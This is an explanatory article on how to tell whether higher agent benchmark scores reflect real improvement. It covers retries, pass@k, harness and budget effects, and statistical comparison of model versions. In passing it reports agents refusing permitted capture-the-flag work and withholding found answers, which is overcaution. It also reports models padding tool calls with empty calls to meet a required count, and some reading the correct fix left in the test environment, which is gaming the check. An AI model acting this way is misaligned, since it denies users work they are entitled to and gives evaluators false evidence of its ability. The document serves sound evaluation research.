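# Whether higher agent benchmark scores come from cleaner work, broader exploration or more retries, and how to track the difference across model versions

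## What a pass rate records and what can raise it

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks, each with an automatic check of the result. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search, a file edit or a shell command, reads the output and chooses the next call. Developers run the agent on every task and publish the percentage of results that pass the check, called the pass rate. When a new version of a model comes out, readers compare its pass rate with the previous version's and take the difference as progress.

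A pass rate counts only results, so it can rise because of more direct work, a wider search, more attempts, more compute or a change in the test setup.

### One task, from issue to hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in twelve public Python projects. OpenAI helped build it but no longer evaluates models on it (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). Its mechanics are still a useful example because they are simple and many other benchmarks share them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one task that its reviewers rated as sound. A user of sympy, a symbolic mathematics library, reported that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads a variable before assigning it a value. The agent receives this report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests.

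The harness is the software between the model and the code. It supplies prompts and tools, carries out the model's actions and ends the run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a harness that runs as a simple loop. Its opening prompt contains the issue, the available tools and the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the agent may read and write before the harness stops it. Evaluators differ in what they count toward this budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning.

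One independent execution of the agent on one task, from a clean start, is a run. On the sympy task a run might go like this: search for `kernS`, read the function, execute the failing input to see the crash, edit the code, execute the input again, finish. The full record is the trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a chain,

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

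where C₁ is the opening prompt, each G is a piece of model output, each R is the response of a tool, and ⊕ means "followed by". Any claim about how an agent worked has to rest on this chain.

It does not affect the grade. After the run, the evaluator applies the agent's edit and runs two sets of tests. One set checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the reported input. The other checks that the edit hasn't broken anything else, using tests that passed before the original repair and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

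### What one bit leaves out

A pass rate records each run, however long, only as a pass or a fail. In *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark with an exact minimum number of actions for its tasks, task 18 takes at least 20 accesses (the actions the benchmark counts) and allows 30. Five models tried it three times each. Claude and Kimi passed every time, averaging 21.7 and 23.7 accesses. DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM each passed once and failed twice. Pass-or-fail scoring gives those six failures the same value, although two runs gave up one required access short of success, three ran out of budget, and one committed to a wrong state it could not recover from.

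Some failures have little to do with ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs on capture-the-flag tasks, which are offensive cybersecurity exercises. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. A later version that refused less often could score higher without being any better at cybersecurity.

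Agents with similar scores can work differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents with near-equal scores and found measurable differences in workflow in every pair.

### Three explanations, as they appear in logs

If a new version passes the sympy task more often than the old one did, one explanation is cleaner work, meaning that the agent takes fewer wrong turns to reach the same result. Its trajectories would then show fewer failed commands, fewer edits that the agent later undoes, and less backtracking, which means losing progress the run had already made towards a correct solution. A short run is not necessarily clean, since an agent can also save steps by never executing its own fix. In *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*, an analysis from the software company JetBrains, Plantenberg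 and Damonte report that Claude Opus 4.7 performed no executable check in 123 of its runs on 523 tasks, and still solved the task in 68 of those runs.

Broader exploration means that the agent examined more distinct places or hypotheses. Exploration covers the actions that gather information, such as searching and reading, before or between changes. Badertdinov and Golubev measure exploration as a share of all executed actions. This is convenient but doesn't measure breadth, because an agent that opens one file ten times raises its share while looking in only one place. Counts of distinct files and search terms are closer measures of breadth. Hypotheses are harder to count because an agent can hold one without writing it down.

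More retries means more attempts at a step or a whole answer that has just failed. Badertdinov and Golubev count adjacent failed actions that have the same operation, normalised command and file paths. This count leaves out retries where the agent changed its command, whether or not the change made sense.

These explanations can overlap. An agent that reads more files before its first edit may need fewer repairs afterwards, in which case broader exploration leads to cleaner work.

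### Rival causes

A pass rate can also rise for reasons other than how the agent works. A larger token budget alone can raise it, as McFadyen and colleagues found on several benchmarks. A higher reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts, can also be enough to raise it.

The harness also affects the pass rate, sometimes more than the model does. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller edition of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Later spreads look smaller. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with a custom harness, which is still larger than many of the gaps between successive model versions.

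Leaked answers are a third rival explanation for a higher pass rate. Brand and Denain point out that half the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier and that models have probably trained on the projects, their later changes and the issues themselves. For example, one task in the original SWE-bench concerns an option that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores. The hidden test accepts a fix only if it raises a warning in one exact wording, which the issue never mentions. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve from the issue text alone, so an agent that produces the wording has more likely remembered it than worked it out.

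Chance can also raise a pass rate. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agents ten times each on the 500 tasks, and the pass rate of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory removes random choice from the model's output. An improvement from 31% to 33% based on single runs may therefore be due to chance.

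### Four things called retrying

The crudest kind of retry is the blind repeat, in which the agent repeats the failed action without a relevant change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a retry with the same prompt, evidence and workspace uses no information from the failure. It can still succeed, for instance when a timeout caused the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a call that has just failed. It focuses on the way nearly all harnesses append the failed action, word for word, to the text that the model reads next. The paper acknowledges that the error message usually helps capable models.

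Revising after feedback differs from starting afresh because the agent reads an error message or a failed test and changes its approach. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using agents that wrote solvers for optimisation problems and had up to ten attempts. Under one policy, each new attempt started from the task alone. Under the other, the model first diagnosed the failed code, and the next attempt received both the code and the advice. With diagnosis, 66% of retries succeeded, compared with 39% for fresh starts. These rates may overstate the gap on a typical task, because hard tasks use up more retries under whichever policy handles them worse. The feedback must also be available in real use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of evaluators who show the retrying agent a hidden test that it would not have there.

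A resubmission is another final answer within the same run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 resubmissions. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. To stop loops, a second model ended a run once three or more consecutive answers meant the same thing. With correctness feedback, the score partly reflects the evaluator's knowledge.

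Last, someone can launch several separate runs and keep the best. Brand and Denain note that some harnesses do this internally, so a figure that looks like one attempt per task may contain several. How much the extra runs raise the score depends on how the best one is chosen. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex-S, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short programming problems. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests were used to choose the sample, but 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one the model had given the highest average probability. The samples included a correct program for most problems, but the model could not reliably pick it out without the tests.

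### pass@k and pass^k

Two formulas describe separate runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent runs on a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it from n runs, of which c succeeded, with n at least as large as k:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The second number divided by the first is the chance that k runs chosen at random include no success.

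Suppose two of a task's five runs succeed. There are C(5, 2) = 10 pairs of runs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@2 from the observed success rate of 0.4, as 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, is biased. That calculation amounts to drawing the two runs with replacement, so the same failed run can come up twice, and the result is too low on average.

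The second formula, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), gives the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for work such as customer service, where one success in several tries is not good enough:

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

For the same task, pass^2 is C(2, 2)/10 = 0.1. At k = 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary pass rate, which is why that rate is also called pass@1.

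A pass rate is an average over tasks, so it can hide large differences between them. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4% for one agent, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The reported figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never. It therefore helps to split a pass rate into reach and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model can solve at all under a stated rule, such as at least two successes in five runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds in repeated runs on those tasks. A new version can raise its pass rate by improving either one.

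### Two models that both score 75%

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of fixing a bug on each try. The harness allows two independent tries, and A can recognise a working fix. A fails only if both tries fail, so it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Model B has a 75% chance per try and gets only one, so it also scores 75%, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish the two models.

Agents A and B both score 75% when A gets up to two tries per task and B gets one. Their trajectories show the difference, since half of A's runs contain a second try. Giving both agents the same number of tries also shows it. With one try each, A scores 50% and B 75%. With two tries each, and the same ability to recognise success, A stays at 75% and B reaches about 94%.

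The 25-point gain depends on both assumptions about A. If A misread the issue the first time, it will probably misread it again, and the second try adds less than 25 points. If A cannot tell a working fix from a broken one, it has to choose which of its two attempts to submit roughly at random, and its pass rate falls back to 50%. A new version that writes fixes no better than its predecessor but has learned to check them can therefore go from 50% to 75% under unchanged rules, a rise that none of the usual explanations covers.

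The difference matters to buyers who pay per token. Model A needs 1.5 tries per task on average, so if a try costs the same for both models, A costs 50% more per solved task. These buyers want to know a model's token efficiency, or how few tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach, and the price of those tokens. The number of steps is a poor substitute. On one private JetBrains benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the same number of tasks, and Opus took fewer steps on average (184 against 271) but cost more per run ($2.79 against $1.24).

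Safety evaluators, by contrast, want an upper bound on what a model could do for someone with money and patience, who can let A try again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often read pass@k as an upper bound and that pass^k can serve as a lower bound on consistent performance. But the upper bound holds only for k independent runs, and an agent that learns from its failures can exceed it. In DecompGym, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 96.3% of the problems within ten fresh attempts and all of them within three attempts when it diagnosed its failures in between.

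Retries can also mislead forecasters who extrapolate scores. If a benchmark score rose from 50% to 75% because the new version makes a second try, a straight line through the two points predicts 100% for the next release. But a third try would raise the score only to 87.5%, and a fourth to about 94%. On a real benchmark the curve would flatten sooner, because the model can't solve some tasks however many independent tries it makes.

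## Running two versions under the same conditions

The tables that developers publish with a new model rarely compare models under the same conditions. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released in one week of September 2026. The developers had tested their own models but took many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or from one another's announcements. The same model can also have very different scores in two tables. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on the AutomationBench benchmark in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's.

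A controlled comparison needs the same evaluator to run both versions. For *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services ran 38 models in one harness, Simple Strands Agent, testing each on up to three of four coding benchmarks. They collected about 154,000 trajectories, and their settings and results show that an evaluator has to control many conditions.

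### What to fix beforehand

The evaluator should settle these conditions before either version runs, because it is tempting to adjust them after seeing a score.

1. Task set. Both versions need the same tasks, in the same edition of the benchmark and with the same tests. In SWE-bench Verified, Gupta and colleagues found tasks that reject even correct repairs because of faults in their setup, and others that fail when an outside website does not respond. An evaluator who repairs or removes such tasks has to do it for both versions.

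2. Harness version. Old scores can go out of date even if nobody touches the harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace a model behind the same name without notice, and a change to OpenAI's interface broke several of their harnesses. It is safer to run the old version again than to reuse its score from the last release.

3. Tools. Two tools with the same name can behave differently. If a model asks to replace one occurrence of a function call, one editing tool may silently change every occurrence, while another rejects the request and explains why. Internet access also belongs on this list.

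4. Prompts. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, the prompt tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 then withheld answers even when it had found the right information. An identical prompt can also affect two models differently. Gupta and colleagues told Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, so that they would test their ideas instead of reasoning at length. Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the number, which would ruin any count of actions.

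5. Reasoning effort and temperature. The same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning in two versions, so it helps to record the tokens each one used.

6. Token and time limits, including any cap on steps. One limit gives one point on the curve of score against budget, and the versions may rank differently elsewhere on it.

7. Feedback. The rules should state whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong, how many answers it may submit, and when the harness itself starts another attempt.

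8. Machine resources. These are memory, processors, network capacity and the number of runs that share a machine. The rate at which the provider answers requests matters too.

9. Infrastructure failures. Suppose a version solves 350 of 500 tasks and server errors end ten of the other runs. If those ten count as failures, the score is 70.0%. If the evaluator drops them, it is 71.4%. Gupta and colleagues count them all as failures, because dropping runs can inflate a score. The drawback is that an overloaded server then lowers the score of whichever model depends on it. Publishing the number of such failures for each version lets readers calculate the score both ways.

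### How far conditions alone move a score

The table below gives the change in pass rate for pairs of models under two sets of conditions. In each pair, the second model is a later version of the first or a further-trained copy of it. The first four rows are based on results from Gupta and colleagues, and the last on results from Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Models compared | Benchmark | Change in points | Change under other conditions |
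| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | Deep-SWE | +5.4 (developer's own scores) | +1.8 (one common harness) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | Deep-SWE | −3.9 (developer's own scores) | +3.5 (one common harness) |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3 | Terminal-Bench 2 | +12.4 (with memory and time limits) | +6.1 (without) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2 | +7.4 (with memory and time limits) | +12.4 (without) |
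| Qwen3-32B → DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | +10.5 (recommended temperatures) | −3.1 (temperature 0) |

Deep-SWE has only 113 tasks, so the differences in the first two rows may be due to chance. Even so, a reader of OpenAI's own figures would conclude that GPT-6 Sol was a step backwards, while a reader of the common harness results would probably conclude the opposite.

Terminal-Bench 2 gives an agent 89 command-line tasks, with limits on memory and time. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 models with and without these limits. They summarise the gain from removing the limits as about 5 to 10 points, but individual models gained between 0.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4) and 11.9 (GPT-5.2), with an average of 5.6. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, such as compiling the game Doom for a different type of processor.

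A time limit on this benchmark includes time spent installing software, waiting for the model's server and repeating failed requests, as well as the agent's own work. Tasks running on the same machine also share its network connection, which slows the downloads that nearly every task needs. An evaluator who tests the new version when the server and network are less busy could therefore record an improvement that has nothing to do with the model.

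Lifting the limits halves the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3, perhaps because GPT-5.3 mostly finishes sooner and solves few tasks that GPT-5.2 couldn't solve with more time. The gain from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 grows instead, perhaps because only Sonnet 4.5 can use the extra time. Each score has a margin of error of about four points or more, so the true changes in the gains could be much smaller or larger.

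The last row concerns temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. DeepSWE-preview (a model, not the benchmark of a similar name) is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding. In R2E-Gym, the harness used for that training, it beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points when each model runs at its recommended temperature, but falls behind at temperature 0. Each figure is an average of ten runs on 500 tasks, so this reversal is very unlikely to be chance.

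Higher reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. They tested three of the models at two effort settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 ran with no extended reasoning and with high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini ran with low and high effort. Higher effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. The models date from 2025, and high effort for the two Claude models meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not apply to current models. Still, it means an evaluator can't assume that a version tested at a higher setting had an advantage, or correct for the difference afterwards.

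### One common harness, or each model's best

An evaluator can run every model in one common harness or run each model in the harness that suits it best. With a common harness, the surrounding software is the same, so the evaluator can credit a difference in results to the model. The evaluator also doesn't have to judge how much tuning each model deserves. Without a common harness, Marie writes, a developer searches for good settings for its new model, then compares it with older or lower-effort results for its competitors.

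The main objection to using a common harness is that it can suit one model much better than another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, in two harnesses. It solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Either harness could have served as the common one, but the two models are about level in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 leads by 32 points in nano-agent. Some of this difference may come from the limits on tool calls, which were 500 per run in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym.

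In Simple Strands Agent, Gupta and colleagues keep the basic loop, the feedback from tools and the rules for counting failures the same for every model, but adapt a few details to each model family. GPT models edit code in their preferred patch format. Grok 4.2 gets separate tools for viewing and editing, and sees files without line numbers because it tends to confuse the numbers with the text. For Gemini and Grok models, general encouragement to use tools replaces the numerical target.

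They compared their results with 66 scores published by developers or benchmark operators. The published score fell within the 95% interval around their own in 44 cases, and their own score was higher in 17 and lower in five. Matching or exceeding 61 of the 66 published scores is good evidence that a simple loop doesn't hold most models back. It is weaker evidence that published scores are comparable, because a third of them fell outside the interval. On Terminal-Bench 2, for example, Gemini 3 Flash reached 63.6% against a published 47.6%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, some models could also read the correct fix in the project history left in the test environment.

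The shared loop also doesn't make every pair of versions in the study comparable. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 ran at high effort and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. On Terminal-Bench 2, Sonnet 4.5 had a large reasoning budget, while Sonnet 4.6 ran with extended reasoning turned off. These choices are reasonable for reproducing published scores, but they mean that effort could explain any difference between the versions.

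The largest harness effect so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at $19,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

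More reasoning effort can't explain this gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Standard run used maximum effort and the 99.9% run only high effort. With effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter. On the combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. This fits the idea that a model in the Standard harness spends much of its budget relearning what it had already understood.

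OpenAI had argued for such a harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The two settings retain the model's reasoning and condense old context. The argument is persuasive because developers who build products on the model can switch on both settings, so a test without them underestimates what those products could do.

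A comparison can mislead when only one side runs in its preferred harness. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% in OpenAI's own harness with an official 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, later claimed 99.95% for Opus 5 in the Strands harness. This vendor figure would be comparable with ARC Prize's only if both used the same games and rules. Many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's, compared its 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, a difference of 92 points. When both models run in the Standard harness, the difference is 55 points, which is still a very large gain. The other 37 points come from switching harness.

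The common harness is the right default for judging whether a new model version is better, as long as it doesn't severely limit either version. Tailored harnesses are a fairer way to compare the versions at their best if each harness gets a similar amount of tuning. When a developer updates the model and the harness together, running both models in both harnesses gives four scores. Comparing them shows how much the new model improves the score in the old harness, how much the new harness improves the old model's score, and whether the two improvements depend on each other.

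### How much of the difference is chance

Two versions run under identical conditions can still get different results by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this with three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This gives 60,000 trajectories, the total they report. Their introduction mentions only ten runs of six agent configurations, which would give 30,000. That count includes each pair of model and harness but leaves out the two temperatures.

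The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Its first 93 tokens were identical, but then the wording of its reasoning diverged slightly, and it searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. It put the method in the wrong place and failed in the first run, and succeeded in the second. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of work in business software that gives partial credit. On one of its tasks, one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started from the same state each time.

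The number of runs that each version needs depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

n ≥ 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect. For the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84. With σ at 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per version, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

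Many evaluators can afford only one run per version. Suppose the old version passes 350 of 500 tasks and the new one 360, or 70% and 72%. If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated samples, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 5.7 points

so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 7.7. But the samples are not unrelated, because both versions attempted the same tasks. Pairing the results task by task gives this table:

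| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 330 | 20 (lost) |
| Old version fails | 30 (gained) | 120 |

The 450 tasks on which the versions agree don't affect the difference, which is (30 − 20)/500, or 2 points. With g for tasks gained, l for tasks lost and N for all tasks, the margin is

1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)²/N) / N ≈ 2.8 points

Pairing halves the margin of error without extra runs, because each task's difficulty affects both versions and cancels out. The interval still runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance. A fair coin tossed fifty times gives a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five.

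The 30 gained tasks are also not a reliable list of what the new version has learned, because results on individual tasks vary between runs of the same model. Gupta and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 76.8% in at least one of two. The difference of 4.8 points is the chance that a first run fails on a task and a second succeeds. On 500 tasks, two runs of the same model would therefore show about 24 tasks gained and 24 lost, nearly as many changes as in the example. An older paper, *SWE-agent* (2024), reports a larger gap. Six runs of one agent each scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

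Repeated runs reduce this noise. If both versions in the example vary from run to run as much as Sonnet 4, that variation accounts for nearly all of the 2.8-point margin, and five runs per version would cut the margin to about 1.3 points. Repeated runs also give a success rate for each task. A rise from zero successes in five runs to five very probably reflects a real change, while a rise from two to three may not.

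More runs don't make up for a small set of tasks. Gupta and colleagues report a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, from five runs on 500 tasks. Their calculation treats the 2,500 results as independent, although five attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Their figures for one and two attempts imply a margin of about 0.5 points for repeating the test on the same 500 tasks, and about 3.3 points for running it on 500 new, similar tasks. More runs on the original tasks would hardly reduce the 3.3-point margin.

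## Comparing versions across token budgets

Giving both versions the same token limit makes the comparison fair only at that limit, because their curves of success against tokens can cross. If they do, evaluators who stop runs at 1 million and 10 million tokens may rank the versions in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

### Building the curve from finished runs

One set of runs with a generous limit gives the whole curve below that limit. Suppose an evaluator runs one version on a task five times, allowing 10 million tokens per run. Three runs reach a correct answer, after 0.6, 1.5 and 4 million tokens, and the other two never do. The success rate is 0% for any budget below 0.6 million tokens, 20% from there to 1.5 million, 40% from there to 4 million, and 60% up to the limit. Averaging over all tasks gives the cumulative success curve, which McFadyen and colleagues write as

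S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is run i's final credit (1 or 0 on most benchmarks), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that credit. The last factor is 1 once the budget t reaches κᵢ, and 0 before that.

This curve can't fall as the token budget grows, because an agent that finds the right answer after 1 million tokens still counts as successful at 3 million, even if it has since replaced that answer with a wrong one. The curve therefore measures how often the agent ever reached a right answer, which may be more often than it would have submitted one.

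The evaluator also needs to know how many tokens a run had used at each step, and some tools don't record this. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, gets the exact token count at each success from the logs of OpenAI's Codex, which store a running total of output tokens after every model response. For Anthropic's Claude Code, it had to estimate these counts, so only the endpoint of each Claude curve is exact. Providers also differ in how they count reasoning tokens and cached input (text the model has already read and rereads at a discounted price). The token comparison in *DecompGym* covers eleven models but leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose tool reports no comparable total.

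Stopping a long run early, or reading its state partway through, is different from telling an agent at the start that its budget is small. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, explains why in a note on ways to summarise such curves. An agent might plan differently for different budgets, as people do for a day's work and a week's. If it expects 10 million tokens, it may use the first million reading the code and have nothing to show for it yet, whereas with a stated limit of 1 million it might have tried a quick fix. The two methods give the same curve only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. METR recommends telling agents their budget and scoring rule, but adds that the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

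If the new version plans further ahead than the old one, its curve will look worse than it should at small budgets, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that it is slower. A few extra runs with a small token limit stated in the prompt would check for this.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built such curves for three successive models from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, all ran in the same simple harness at high reasoning effort. When a run's working text grew past 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, so that the run could use more text than the model can read at once. Each model attempted each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether its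 answers were correct and five times without.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published evaluations typically allow and the budget in this study. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
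| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The other two benchmarks reuse data from earlier AISI tests, with five runs per task and feedback throughout. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. In the other, The Last Ones, five models attempted a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network with up to 100 million tokens per run.

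AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 blog post about the same line of work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. The paper's gains on these two software benchmarks are much smaller and look negligible. The figures are compatible because they start from different budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2, the paper's 1.3-point gain covers only the step from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the budget, and on that scale this step is about a seventh of the step from 1 million to 10 million. At the same rate, the full step would add about 9 points, so scores would have to rise faster at lower budgets to explain the rest of the difference.

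The post doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The models finished at about 66% on average on these two benchmarks, so at 1 million tokens they had reached about 41% under the first reading or about 53% under the second. Either way, a limit of 1 million tokens misses much of the final score, and raising it to 7 million captures most of the difference.

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the last doubling of the token budget adds less than about 0.3 points, which corresponds to 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench 2 at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier, while the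 later ones mostly kept improving, so a small budget would hide part of the difference between generations. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve public problems, which newer models may have seen in training.

A curve can flatten because the model has stopped finding new approaches or because it has little left to complete. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened with few of the steps done, while the curve for Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model, flattened with most of them done.

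### Reach, token efficiency and reliability

A higher curve can come from gains in reach, token efficiency or reliability. McFadyen and colleagues separated these by running three regressions on each benchmark except The Last Ones, which has only one task.

Reach is whether a model succeeded in at least two runs of a task. Token efficiency is the median number of output tokens that successful runs used up to the first success. Reliability is the share of runs that succeeded. The regressions for token efficiency and reliability cover only tasks that the model solved at least twice. Each regression estimates how the outcome changes with the model's release date, the task's difficulty, and the interaction between the two. Difficulty is the median success rate across models. For reach and reliability, this median excludes the model being examined, so that its own successes can't make a task look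 easy.

Release dates are rescaled so that the oldest and newest models on a benchmark are one unit apart. A coefficient of 0.488 for reach therefore means a fitted rise of 48.8 percentage points from oldest to newest, on a task of average difficulty. Efficiency is measured using the base-10 logarithm of tokens, so its coefficient of −0.599 for the capture-the-flag tasks means that the newest model needs 10 to the power −0.599, or 25%, of the oldest model's tokens.

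| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Efficiency coefficient | Change in output tokens | Reliability (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 | −0.599 | −75% | +21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | +24.8 | −0.174 | −33% | +14.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | +3.5 | −0.092 | −19% | +10.2 |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | −0.165 (not significant) | −32% | +60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +0.030 (not significant) | +7% | +22.3 |
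| HealthBench Hard | +9.7 | −0.294 | −49% | +0.9 (not significant) |

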